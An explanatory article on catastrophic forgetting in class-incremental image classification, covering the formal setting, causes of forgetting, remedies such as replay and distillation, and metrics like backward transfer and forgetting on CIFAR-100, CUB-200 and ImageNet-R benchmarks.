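# Catastrophic forgetting and the class-incremental benchmarks on CIFAR-100, CUB-200 and ImageNet-R

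## What class-incremental learning is

In class-incremental learning, an image classifier has to learn new classes in stages, without going back to the old training images, and still tell all the classes apart at the end. Ordinary training avoids this difficulty because the neural network learns from a shuffled mixture of images from every class. If engineers later train the finished network only on images of new classes, its accuracy on the old classes collapses. This collapse is usually called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) traces the name to Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, who demonstrated the effect in simple networks in 1989 and found it far worse than forgetting in people.

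Class-incremental learning is part of continual learning, the study of models that learn from a changing stream of data. Its present form comes largely from *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016), which found no agreed way to test such classifiers and proposed one. The protocol puts the classes of a dataset in a fixed random order, trains the model on one group of classes at a time, and after each group tests it on all the classes trained so far. The standard benchmarks still follow this protocol, using existing image collections such as CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), CUB-200 (bird species) and ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects).

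### The formal setting

In class-incremental learning, a classifier learns new classes in stages, for example birds and dogs first, then tigers and fish. *Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which gives this example, defines the setting with a sequence of training sets D₁, D₂, …, D_B. Each set D_b contains labelled images from its own set of classes Y_b, and no class occurs in two of these sets. Each stage of training, with its classes and images, is called a task (other authors write session, step or phase). While training on task b, the learner may use only D_b. After task b, it is tested on every class in Y₁ ∪ Y₂ ∪ … ∪ Y_b, and the aim is to minimize the probability of mislabelling a new image from any of those classes.

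In the example, Y₁ is {bird, dog} and Y₂ is {tiger, fish}. The bird and dog photographs are no longer available when the tiger and fish photographs arrive. The test after the second task includes photographs of all four animals, and the classifier must pick one of the four labels for each photograph without being told which task it came from.

Within a task, the learner may train on each image any number of times. Zhou and colleagues list several variants, in which old classes may reappear in later tasks, each class may have only a few images, or each image may be used in training only once. The benchmarks on CIFAR-100, CUB-200 and ImageNet-R normally use the strict version, in which tasks share no classes.

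### Three scenarios that share the same training

Two related problems also involve training in stages, and papers have often confused them with class-incremental learning. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019) distinguished the three in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, after noticing that some methods did very well in one experimental setting and failed badly in another.

In task-incremental learning, the classifier is told which task each test image comes from. If task 1 contains birds and dogs, the classifier only has to choose between those two for a task 1 image, and never has to tell a dog from a tiger in another task. In domain-incremental learning, the classes stay the same but the style of the images changes. Task 1 might contain photographs of birds and dogs, and task 2 clip-art of birds and dogs. The classifier isn't told the task at test time, but it doesn't need to know because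 the possible answers are "bird" and "dog" in both tasks.

van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, put the distinction in terms of the function to be learned. A task-incremental learner maps an image plus a task to a label within that task. A domain-incremental learner maps an image to a label from one shared list. A class-incremental learner maps an image to a task and a label within it, which together amount to a single label from the full list of classes.

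If the task is given at test time, one could train a separate small network per task, one for birds and dogs and another for tigers and fish, and use the one for the given task. Forgetting is then impossible, because the first network is never trained again. Without the task label, the two networks are not enough. Given a photograph of a dog, the tiger–fish network will still answer "tiger" or "fish", possibly with high confidence, and its training did not cover images of anything else.

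Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, make this precise by splitting the probability of a class into two factors:

P(class | image) = P(class | image, task) × P(task | image)

The factor P(class | image, task) is within-task prediction, which is all that task-incremental learning needs. The factor P(task | image) is task prediction. For example, a classifier shown a photograph of a dog might give "dog" a probability of 0.95 within task 1 (dog and bird), but give task 1 only 0.3 and task 2 (tiger and fish) 0.7. The probability of "dog" is then 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. If the classifier gives "tiger" 0.9 within task 2, the probability of "tiger" is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so it wrongly answers "tiger". In task-incremental learning, where the task is given, it would correctly answer "dog" with 95% confidence.

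The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class, so the two factors contribute separately here. The choice between dog and bird adds about 0.05, and the choice of task adds about 1.20. Kim and colleagues prove that the overall loss is small if and only if the losses on both factors are small. A method that only perfects the distinctions inside each task therefore cannot achieve a small overall loss.

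The difficulty in class-incremental learning is that the model must distinguish classes it never trained on together. *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning* (Khademi Nori and Kim, 2024) treats a classifier over N classes as a set of two-way classifiers, one for each pair. If task 1 contains birds and dogs and task 2 contains tigers and fish, training covers only two of the six pairs. The other four (bird–tiger, bird–fish, dog–tiger, dog–fish) never appear in the same training set, yet the final test includes them all. The proportion of pairs missing from training grows with the number of tasks. A hundred classes in ten equal tasks make 4,950 pairs, and only 450 of them fall inside a task.

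The terms "task-based" and "task-incremental" are easy to confuse. In task-based continual learning, the training data arrive task by task, with clear boundaries. In task-incremental learning, the tester tells the model which task each test input comes from. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the two properties are independent, and the benchmarks on CIFAR-100, CUB-200 and ImageNet-R are both task-based and class-incremental.

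### What counts as a solution

Rebuffi and colleagues set three conditions for calling an algorithm class-incremental:

1. It can learn from a stream in which examples of different classes turn up at different times.
2. At any moment it provides a competitive classifier for all the classes observed so far.
3. Its computation and memory stay bounded, or at least grow very slowly, as the number of classes rises.

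Without the limit on resources, the problem would be trivial. One could store every training image and retrain an ordinary classifier on all of them whenever new classes arrive, so forgetting would not arise. The limit also rules out the plain nearest-neighbour classifier, which has to keep all the old images to compare each new one with them.

*Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives three practical reasons not to store all the data and retrain on it. Some devices, such as robots, lack the space to keep all the data they come across. Some data, such as patients' records under health legislation, must not be kept. Repeated training from scratch is also expensive. According to *Continual Learning* (Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues, 2023), industry usually retrains from scratch on old and new data together, although a single recent large model can take more than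 10,000 days of GPU time.

These reasons do not all support the same rules. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, calculated that storing all of CLEAR, a large continual-learning benchmark, costs at most six cents a month on Google's cloud service, while one training run on it costs around $100. If money is the concern, it makes sense to limit computation. They did this by letting every method keep all the old images but fixing the number of training steps per stage. None of the established methods they tested beat a simple baseline that trains on a uniform random sample of everything in storage.

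Most research limits storage rather than computation. Verwimp and colleagues reviewed 77 continual-learning papers from four major conferences in 2022 and 2023. All but three limited the number of stored samples, while more than half did not mention how much computation their methods needed. The resource condition in *iCaRL* covers both, but researchers have mostly enforced the memory part. A memory limit suits a hospital that has to delete its images, but it is a poor model of a company that wants to spend less on training.

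### The parts of a classifier

A neural image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, written φ, makes up nearly all of the network. It turns an image x into a list of numbers φ(x), the feature vector, and after good training images of similar things have similar feature vectors. On top of it sits a classification layer with one weight vector w_k for each class k. Multiplying w_k and φ(x) entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score for class k, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

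P(k | x) = exp(w_k · φ(x)) / Σ_j exp(w_j · φ(x))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the classes, so raising one class's score lowers every other class's probability. In the example, the model has weight vectors for bird and dog after the first task, and the second task adds two more for tiger and fish. All four classes share one feature extractor, so training on tigers and fish also changes the features that the bird and dog weights depend on.

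A prototype classifier does not use these weights. It averages the feature vectors of each class's images into a single vector, the prototype, and gives a new image the label of the nearest prototype. If the feature extractor never changes, the learner can compute the bird prototype once, during the first task, and needs no bird images afterwards. If the extractor changes, the prototype goes out of date, and recomputing it requires bird images.

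This is one use for exemplars, a small store of old training images that some methods may keep. Exemplars strictly break the rule that only the current data are available, but the literature permits them. *iCaRL* mixes them into the training set of each new task, which researchers call replay or rehearsal, and also computes the prototypes from them. On CIFAR-100 it stores at most 2,000 images in total, which leaves 20 of the original 500 training images per class once all 100 classes have arrived. The algorithm adds images one by one, keeping the average feature vector of the chosen images as close as possible to the average of the whole class. Other methods fix the number of exemplars per class and let the store grow. Scores obtained with different numbers of exemplars are not comparable, because a store that held everything would turn the problem back into ordinary training. A method with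 no exemplars ("exemplar-free") therefore faces a harder problem than one with 20 per class.

A pre-trained model is a network that has already learned from a large dataset before the first task begins. The dataset is usually ImageNet, which has more than a million labelled photographs. Masana and colleagues trained every network in their comparison from scratch, because the classes in pre-training data could bias the results. Momeni and Liu (2025), in *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning*, call this risk information leakage. For example, if the pre-training labels included dogs, a later task that introduces dogs is not new to the model. They still use pre-trained models, but choose ones that learned without labels. Newer methods mostly start from a pre-trained model, which considerably changes what their benchmark scores mean.

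### The two reference points

An accuracy of, say, 60% on a class-incremental benchmark tells a reader little without something to compare it with. Two reference points usually serve.

Sequential fine-tuning, the lower baseline, trains the network on each task in turn with no protection against forgetting. Masana and colleagues compared two versions, one that computes the softmax over all classes seen so far and one that computes it over only the current task's classes. Without exemplars, the current-task version forgot much less and was a much stronger baseline. A method that beats "fine-tuning" may therefore have beaten either a weak baseline or a fairly strong one.

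Joint training, the upper reference, uses the images of all classes at once. Its score depends heavily on the network. On CIFAR-100, it reached 49.78% with a small convolutional network in the experiments of van de Ven and colleagues, 68.6% with the 32-layer network in *iCaRL*, and 90.30% with the pre-trained model DINOv2-base in Momeni and Liu's survey. A method's gap to joint training is therefore meaningful only when both scores come from the same network.

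"Reference" is a safer term for joint training than "upper bound", which many papers use, because joint training does not always score highest. Momeni and Liu also call it an upper bound, but in their results on CLINC, a dataset of 150 kinds of request to a dialogue system, a method that freezes a pre-trained language model and fits simple statistics to each class scored 96.62%, against 95.33% for joint fine-tuning of the same model.

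Van de Ven and colleagues compared the three scenarios by splitting CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and running the same methods under each scenario. The table below gives final accuracies in per cent. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks. The replay method kept 100 images per class.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
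|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 61.43 | 18.42 | 7.71 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 76.34 | 21.65 | 8.24 |
| Replay of stored images | 76.43 | 39.00 | 37.57 |
| Joint training | 78.78 | 46.85 | 49.78 |

Elastic weight consolidation closes most of the gap to joint training when the network is told which task each test image comes from, but it helps very little when the network has to infer the task. Replay does better in that case, perhaps because the network trains on stored images of old classes together with the new ones, but it scores 12 points below joint training even when a fifth of the data is stored.

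A simple explanation for fine-tuning's 7.71% is that the network only predicts classes from the last task. With ten equal tasks, such a network could score at most 10%, even if it classified the last task perfectly. Rebuffi and colleagues found that a network fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 in ten batches of ten classes predicted only classes from the final batch.

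## Why a network forgets old classes

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights, so training on new images changes the weights that the old classes depend on. Cognitive scientists discovered how severe the resulting forgetting can be when they tested networks as models of human memory.

### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a 1 (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that contain a 2. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that the network's score on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five training trials on the second. After five more trials the score was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none of the old sums right.

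People forget much more slowly than networks do. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood taught volunteers to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", for example) and then to pair the same syllables with different adjectives. The volunteers forgot the first list gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a similar task, it forgot the first list abruptly.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same effect in networks that studied items one after another and then had to recognize them. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they studied new ones. They also didn't get steadily better at telling studied items from unfamiliar ones as they learned more, and sometimes got worse. Ratcliff tried several modified networks, including one that began with some memories already in place, but none solved these problems.

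French explains the effect by treating the weights as coordinates of a point. Training on the ones moves the network to a point where it gets the ones right. Training on the twos then moves it to a point where it gets the twos right, and nothing in that training keeps it near a point that works for both. Each sum is spread over many shared weights, which lets the network generalize to inputs it hasn't seen but also makes new learning disturb what it learned before.

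A score of zero on old material can overstate how much a network has forgotten. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly. French adds that later work found cases of more severe loss. In image classification, a network's features may still distinguish old classes that its classifier never predicts.

### Stability and plasticity

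Zhou and colleagues define stability as the ability to keep former knowledge and plasticity as the ability to adapt to new patterns. A network needs both, but increasing one tends to reduce the other. Making every weight easy to change favours plasticity, so the network tends to lose former knowledge. Fixing every weight would prevent that loss, but the network could then learn nothing new.

Masana and colleagues tested two near-extremes on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes. Their networks all began with 80.7% accuracy on the first ten classes. Sequential fine-tuning, which leaves every weight free to change, ended at 7.9% on all 100. Another version froze the feature extractor after the first task and fixed each class's weights once its task was over, and it ended at 14.4%. It kept its features, but features learned from ten classes describe the other ninety poorly. Masana and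 colleagues call this failure to learn new classes intransigence, and note that freezing works much better after a larger or more varied first task.

"Class-Incremental Learning: Survey and Performance Evaluation on Image Classification" lists four causes of forgetting. Two are changes in the weights and the resulting changes in the network's activations. Both alter the feature vectors, so they can be treated together as feature drift. The other two are a bias in the classification layer towards recent classes, and confusion between classes from different tasks. Feature drift also harms a task-incremental learner, but the bias and the confusion matter only when the classifier has to compare classes across tasks.

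### Bias in the class weights

The bias follows from the training loss. Let s_k = w_k · φ(x) be the score of class k for an image x whose correct class is y. With the softmax function, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −log P(y | x) = −s_y + log Σ_j exp(s_j)

Differentiating with respect to the score of class k gives

∂L/∂s_k = P(k | x) − [k = y]

where the square bracket equals 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise. Since s_k depends on w_k through the product with φ(x), the gradient for the weight vector is (P(k | x) − [k = y]) φ(x). Gradient descent takes a step of size η in the opposite direction:

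w_k ← w_k − η (P(k | x) − [k = y]) φ(x)

If the batches contain no images of old classes, the bracket is 0 for every old class at every step. The update for an old class is then −η P(k | x) φ(x), which changes its score on the same image by −η P(k | x) ‖φ(x)‖². The probability and the squared length are both positive, so the score always falls.

Suppose the network from the earlier example is trained on a photograph of a tiger and assigns a probability of 0.2 to bird, 0.3 to dog, 0.4 to tiger and 0.1 to fish. With a step size of 0.1 and a feature vector of length 1, the update lowers the scores of bird, dog and fish by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01, and raises the score of tiger by 0.06. The next photograph may show a fish and raise the score of fish, but no photograph in this task raises the score of bird or dog.

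A training step on a tiger photograph x changes the score of "dog" on a dog photograph x′ by −η P(dog | x) φ(x) · φ(x′), where η is the learning rate and φ gives an image's feature vector. Forgetting therefore depends on how much the feature vectors of the tiger and the dog overlap. Many convolutional networks end with an operation that removes negative values from the features, so the product of two feature vectors can't be negative. As long as the features stay fixed, no step on new images can then raise an old class's score on any image.

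Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, work out the total effect of such training when the feature extractor is frozen and only the output layer learns. They use squared error in place of cross-entropy, which gives an exact formula for the change in the outputs on old images after training on a new task:

Δf_A = −K_AB (K_BB + λI)⁻¹ r_B

For each output class, K_AB holds the products φ(x) · φ(x′) between old and new images, and K_BB holds the same products among the new images. The vector r_B is the network's error on the new images before it trains on them, and λ is the strength of an optional penalty on moving the weights. For example, suppose a dog photograph and a tiger photograph have feature vectors of length 1 with a product of 0.6, and there is no penalty. If the "dog" output on the tiger is 0.5 when it should be 0, training removes that error and lowers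 the "dog" output on the dog photograph by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The formula therefore gives the forgetting before any training on the new task. On a frozen ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, the predicted and actual changes pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.994). The formula is only approximate with softmax.

Rebuffi and colleagues showed this bias by training several methods on CIFAR-100, ten classes at a time, and plotting a confusion matrix for each. A confusion matrix is a table of true classes against predicted classes, so a perfect classifier fills only the diagonal. The fine-tuned network predicted only the last ten classes. A network trained with distillation, which trains it to reproduce its earlier outputs, spread its predictions more widely but was still biased towards recent classes. Their own method, iCaRL, had no visible bias towards early or late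 classes.

The frozen network was instead biased towards classes from the first batch, on which it had learned its features. Freezing each class's weights after its task stops later images from pushing them down, but then no training step puts the scores of different tasks on a common scale.

Masana and colleagues found that, in the classification layer of iCaRL's network, recent classes had longer weight vectors and higher bias terms (constants added to the scores), even though training used 2,000 exemplars. iCaRL avoids this effect because it doesn't classify with these weights.

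Freezing the old classes' weights stops the downward push but does not fix much on its own. When Masana and colleagues did this during fine-tuning, accuracy after ten tasks rose from 7.9% to 10.1%. The new classes' scores were still not calibrated against those of the old classes, and the features still changed.

### Drift of the features

A network can also stop recognizing an old class even if that class's classifier weights stay the same. Suppose that after the first task a dog photograph has the feature vector (2, 0), and the classifier weights are (1, 0) for dog and (0, 1) for bird. The scores are 2 for dog and 0 for bird, so the network answers "dog". Training on tigers and fish then changes the feature extractor, which changes the photograph's feature vector to (0.5, 1.5). The scores are now 0.5 for dog and 1.5 for bird, so the network answers "bird".

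Rebuffi and colleagues describe the class weights as decoupled from the feature extractor, so whenever the extractor changes, all the weight vectors need updating too. Without old images, there is no data for updating the weights of the old classes. In the example, the network confuses two classes of the same task, which is why drift also hurts a task-incremental learner.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) followed individual features of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, as it learned one task after another. Old features lost their alignment with the probe used to read them, and this happened more gradually in the class-incremental case study than in the task-incremental one. This was surprising because the class-incremental loss has an extra term that suppresses old features. The results also suggested that old and new features overlap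 and interfere. This is only one case study, but it does not support the idea that class-incremental learning is harder because the features decay faster.

### Classes that never share a training set

Even a network that forgot nothing could fail the final test. For example, it might learn to tell birds from dogs in one task by checking for feathers, and tigers from fish in another by checking for legs. Both checks work within their tasks, but dogs and tigers both have legs and no feathers, so these features can't separate them. The network never had a reason to learn a feature that could, because no training set contained both animals.

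Masana and colleagues call this inter-task confusion and point out that it affects every layer of the network. Raising or lowering the scores of whole tasks can correct bias in the class weights, which is a separate problem, but it does not help if the feature vectors of dogs and tigers coincide. In practice the features will rarely coincide completely, because networks learn many more features than they need and the first layers tend to detect general patterns such as edges. The severity of the confusion therefore depends on what the features capture.

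### How much each cause contributes

Experiments can remove one cause of forgetting at a time, but because the causes interact, the total can't be divided into a separate share for each. The most useful test is to tell the network which task an image belongs to. It then can't confuse classes from different tasks, so any remaining mistakes are between classes in the same task.

In the previous section's comparison of scenarios on CIFAR-100, fine-tuning scored about 17 points below joint training when the task was known and 42 points below when it was not. This suggests that much of the loss comes from comparisons between tasks. Some of the 17 points may not be forgetting, because joint training also learns better features from seeing all the classes at once.

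A similar-looking test in *DualPrompt* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measures something narrower. DualPrompt keeps a pre-trained vision transformer frozen and trains small sets of extra vectors, called prompts, that change how it processes an image. All tasks share one set, and each task also has its own. At test time, the method guesses the task from the image to choose a task's prompt. On ImageNet-R, split into ten tasks of 20 classes, it guessed correctly for only 55.8% of the images and reached a final accuracy of 68.13%. When it was given the true task, accuracy rose to 71.97%.

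Using the true task to choose the prompt raised accuracy by less than four points, although almost half the guesses had been wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared prompt remains useful when the specific one is wrong, and that wrong guesses tend to land on similar tasks. The classifier still had to choose among all 200 classes, however, so it could still confuse classes from different tasks. Joint training reached 79.13%, about seven points more than DualPrompt with the true task. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining forgetting to bias in the classification layer, but the test can't distinguish that bias from confusion between classes from different tasks. Part of the gap may also come from the training method, since their joint training adjusted the whole network and DualPrompt adjusts only the prompts and the classification layer.

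### How the remedies act

iCaRL uses distillation as well as replay and prototypes. Rebuffi and colleagues removed these three parts in different combinations. The table gives the average accuracy over all stages on CIFAR-100, in per cent.

| Classes per task | Full iCaRL | Class weights instead of prototypes | No distillation | Replay only | Distillation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.0 | 36.6 | 57.6 | 57.0 | 11.7 |
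| 5 | 61.2 | 50.9 | 57.9 | 56.7 | 32.6 |
| 10 | 64.1 | 59.3 | 59.9 | 58.1 | 44.4 |
| 20 | 67.2 | 65.6 | 63.2 | 60.5 | 54.4 |
| 50 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 | 61.5 | 64.5 |

The first two columns of scores use the same feature extractor and differ only in whether they classify with class weights or prototypes. Class weights score about 20 points lower than prototypes with 50 tasks of two classes, but almost the same with two tasks of 50 classes, so errors in the weights evidently build up with each update. The learner recomputes prototypes after each task, which avoids both the bias and the mismatch with changed features, so the comparison doesn't show which problem was worse.

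**Replay** acts on all three causes. When a batch contains a stored dog photograph, the bracket in the gradient is 1 for "dog", so the step raises the score of "dog" instead of lowering it. The photograph also adjusts the dog weights to the current features and trains the network to tell dogs from tigers. Masana and colleagues found that adding 2,000 exemplars to fine-tuning raised the final accuracy from 7.9% to 37.9%.

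Replay is limited by how few old images it stores. When the last ten classes of CIFAR-100 arrive, a store of 2,000 exemplars holds about 22 images for each of the 90 old classes, while each new class has 500. Updates that raise the scores of old classes are therefore rare, and the bias towards new classes persists. A few images may also represent their class badly. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) studies why replay protects some old classes better than others. It uses the gradients of the last layer to measure two effects separately for each class: interference from new images, and the error from using stored images in place of the full training set. Old classes with more interference also tended to have more of this error.

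**Distillation** needs no old images. Before training on a new task, the learner records the probability q_k that the old network gives each old class k on each new image. It then adds a loss that encourages the network to reproduce these probabilities. In its simplest form, this loss has gradient P(k | x) − q_k with respect to the score of old class k, where P is computed over the old classes only. It therefore lowers the score when P(k | x) is above q_k and raises it when P(k | x) is below, which partly counteracts the constant downward push from the ordinary loss. Distillation also restrains feature drift, because large changes in the features would change the outputs.

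Distillation can't do much about confusion between tasks, since the old network never learned new classes such as tigers. It also constrains the network's outputs only on new images, so the outputs for photographs of old classes such as dogs may still change. In the table, distillation alone reaches 44.4% with ten classes per task, against 58.1% for replay alone. With 50 classes per task, distillation does better than replay, perhaps because the only update comes after the network has learned half of the classes together. Distillation doesn't always help when exemplars are available. With two classes per task, iCaRL did slightly better without it, and Masana and colleagues found that simple fine-tuning with exemplars beat more complex methods in several settings.

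Other families of methods address a single cause. Zhou and colleagues sort the field into seven families, which overlap because many methods use ideas from several.

- Parameter regularization adds a penalty ½ Σ Ω_i (θ_i^old − θ_i)², where θ_i is a weight of the network and Ω_i its estimated importance for earlier tasks. This limits drift but doesn't make the scores of different tasks comparable. On Split-MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two, Hidekel and Raviv measured 19.8% for elastic weight consolidation, a method of this family, and 19.7% for no protection at all, against 80.3% for distillation.
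- Model rectification corrects the bias directly. One method, called Bias Correction, multiplies the scores of the newest task's classes by one number and adds another. It fits the two numbers on a small set of images held back from training, which includes old classes.
- Dynamic networks add new parts for new tasks, so that the old parts can stay fixed. Yao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Socialized Division and Collaboration*, argue for this on the ground that each task has its own ideal change to the weights. If these changes conflict, no single shared change can be close to all of them. Their method assigns each task to one of several specialized models.

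The remaining families are data replay, knowledge distillation, prototype-based classification, and data regularization, which uses exemplars to restrict the direction of each weight update.

Frozen pre-trained features eliminate drift because the feature extractor never changes. They can also reduce confusion between tasks, because a network trained on a million varied photographs probably has features that separate dogs from tigers before either class arrives. Pre-training was studied as a way to reduce forgetting before modern image classifiers existed. French describes work by McRae and Hetherington, who pre-trained a network on random samples from a highly structured domain and found that catastrophic interference disappeared in later learning.

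Pre-training does not have this effect if the whole network can still change. Starting from a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues got only 33.61% on CIFAR-100 and 28.87% on ImageNet-R with sequential fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues report 69.49% and 60.57% for a baseline they also call fine-tuning. This gap is much larger than most differences between methods, and it presumably comes from how each team trained the network.

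Freezing the features doesn't guarantee a good classifier either. When Wang and colleagues trained only a classification layer on top of the frozen transformer, it scored 27.01% on ImageNet-R. Its accuracy on old tasks fell by a modest 7.57 points on average, so its best accuracy on each task had averaged about 34%. The low score came mostly from failing to learn the classes in the first place. Wang and colleagues found that other methods also learned less well with a frozen network.

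A prototype classifier has no class weights to train, and with frozen features its prototypes never go out of date. The order in which classes arrive then doesn't affect the final classifier, and its accuracy depends on how well the pre-trained features separate the classes.

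## How forgetting is measured

The CIFAR-100 comparison of the three scenarios gave each method's accuracy after the last task, while the iCaRL results averaged accuracy over all stages of training. The average over stages is usually higher than the final accuracy, so comparing the two is misleading. Both measures can be calculated from the same table of test results, as can the usual measures of forgetting.

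### The accuracy matrix

After each task, researchers test the network on every task it has learned so far and record one accuracy per task. These numbers form the accuracy matrix, in which the entry a(t,j) is the accuracy on the test images of task j after training on task t. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced the matrix at a time when most papers on learning a sequence of tasks reported only an average over all tasks. Here is an example with three tasks of equal size, in per cent:

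| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90 | | |
| Task 2 | 60 | 88 | |
| Task 3 | 40 | 62 | 86 |

The first column shows the network's accuracy on the test images of task 1, which fell from 90% after it learned task 1 to 60% after task 2 and 40% after task 3. The diagonal (90, 88, 86) gives the accuracy on each task just after the network learned it, and the last row gives the accuracies after all three tasks.

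The numbers in a column come from problems of different difficulty. The network scored 90% when it chose among only the classes of task 1, and 40% when it chose among the classes of all three tasks.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also fill in the entries above the diagonal, which are accuracies on tasks the network has not yet learned. From these they calculate forward transfer, the average advantage over an untrained network on the next task. Their network receives a description of the task along with the image, so it might do well on a new task before training on it. A class-incremental classifier has no output for a class it has never seen, so these entries are all zero and forward transfer is not useful.

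### Scores for accuracy

Final average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

A = (1/T) Σ_j a(T,j)

Here T is the number of tasks. In the example, A = (40 + 62 + 86)/3 = 62.7. This average is the most direct measure of how good the finished classifier is.

Average incremental accuracy comes from Rebuffi and colleagues, who plotted accuracy after each batch of classes and averaged the points when they wanted a single number. The network in the example scores 90 after task 1, (60 + 88)/2 = 74 after task 2 and 62.7 after task 3, for an average of 75.6.

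Learning accuracy is the mean of the diagonal, (90 + 88 + 86)/3 = 88. It measures how well the network performs on each task just after learning it, regardless of any later forgetting. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) introduced the name and used "retained accuracy" for the final average.

### Scores for forgetting

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure forgetting by backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on each old task between the moment the network learned it and the end of training:

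BWT = (1/(T−1)) Σ_{j<T} [a(T,j) − a(j,j)]

The sum leaves out the last task, whose accuracy has had no time to change. In the example, accuracy changes by 40 − 90 = −50 on task 1 and by 62 − 88 = −26 on task 2, so backward transfer is their average, −38. A positive value would mean that learning later tasks had improved the network's accuracy on earlier ones.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, proposed the forgetting measure, which starts from the best accuracy the network ever reached on a task:

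F = (1/(T−1)) Σ_{j<T} [max_{t<T} a(t,j) − a(T,j)]

In the example, each task had its best accuracy just after the network learned it, so F is 38, the same as backward transfer with the sign reversed. The two differ when accuracy on an old task rises before it falls. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a first task with accuracies of 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four stages. Its backward transfer is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, but its forgetting is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, because forgetting is measured from the best earlier accuracy rather than the first. Forgetting is therefore never smaller than backward transfer with the sign reversed.

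Chaudhry and colleagues also measured the opposite failure, intransigence, which is the inability to learn a new task. For task k, intransigence is a*_k − a(k,k), where a*_k is the accuracy on task k of a reference model trained on data from tasks 1 to k together. If the reference model in the example scored 84 on task 3, the intransigence for that task would be 84 − 86 = −2.

In class-incremental learning, negative intransigence can be a side effect of bias towards new classes rather than a sign of success. A network that predicts only the newest classes never mistakes a new class for an old one, while the reference model has to tell them all apart. This probably explains why plain fine-tuning had the best score when Zhou and colleagues measured intransigence for many methods.

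Newer papers still use these definitions. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) lists learning accuracy, backward transfer, forgetting from the peak and intransigence, and adds relative forgetting, which divides each drop by the accuracy just after learning. In the example, relative forgetting is 50/90 = 56% for task 1 and 26/88 = 30% for task 2. Kim, Bae and colleagues had already argued for ratios in *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019). The ordinary measure counts a fall from 90% to 80% and a fall from 30% to 20% as 10 points each, although the first loses a ninth of the original accuracy and the second loses a third.

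### The same name for different scores

These names are not standardized, and the differences are large enough to change a comparison:

- Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use ACC for final average accuracy. *Toward industrial use of continual learning* (2024) uses the same abbreviation for mean incremental accuracy. In the example, one ACC is 62.7 and the other is 75.6.
- Chen, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CLDyB*, cite Chaudhry and colleagues for their "average forgetting measure", but subtract the final accuracy from the accuracy just after learning instead of from the best one. Their score is backward transfer with the sign reversed. For the task with accuracies of 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, it gives 0.2 instead of 0.3.
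- The 2018 paper that named learning accuracy also reports "backward transfer and interference". In its results this equals retained accuracy minus learning accuracy, so it is an average over all T tasks, including the last. In the example it is −25.3, where backward transfer is −38.

"Average accuracy" is the most ambiguous term because it can mean the average of any single row of the matrix or an average across the rows. Readers need to check a paper's formula to know which one it reports.

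### Learning little and forgetting little

Final average accuracy, learning accuracy (LA) and backward transfer are linked by a simple identity. The final accuracy on each task equals its accuracy just after learning plus the change since then:

a(T,j) = a(j,j) + [a(T,j) − a(j,j)]

Summing over all tasks gives T × A on the left. On the right, the first terms add up to T × LA. The changes add up to (T − 1) × BWT, because the change for the last task is zero. Dividing by T gives

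A = LA + ((T − 1)/T) × BWT

In the example, 88 + (2/3) × (−38) = 62.7. Any two of the three scores therefore determine the third, if all three come from the same matrix and each task counts equally.

The identity shows why a forgetting score means little on its own, since a network that has learned almost nothing has little to forget. The 2018 paper gives an extreme example on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with each alphabet as a task. Plain sequential training reached a learning accuracy of 5.38% and retained 4.36%. That loss of about one point would be an excellent result judged by forgetting alone, but the paper's own method, which replays stored examples, retained 75.23%.

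On a benchmark of rotated handwritten digits, the same paper compared plain sequential training with elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights. Elastic weight consolidation lost 20.42 points and plain training lost 5.44, but elastic weight consolidation finished ahead, at 57.96% against 53.38%, because it had initially learned each task much better (78.38% against 58.82%).

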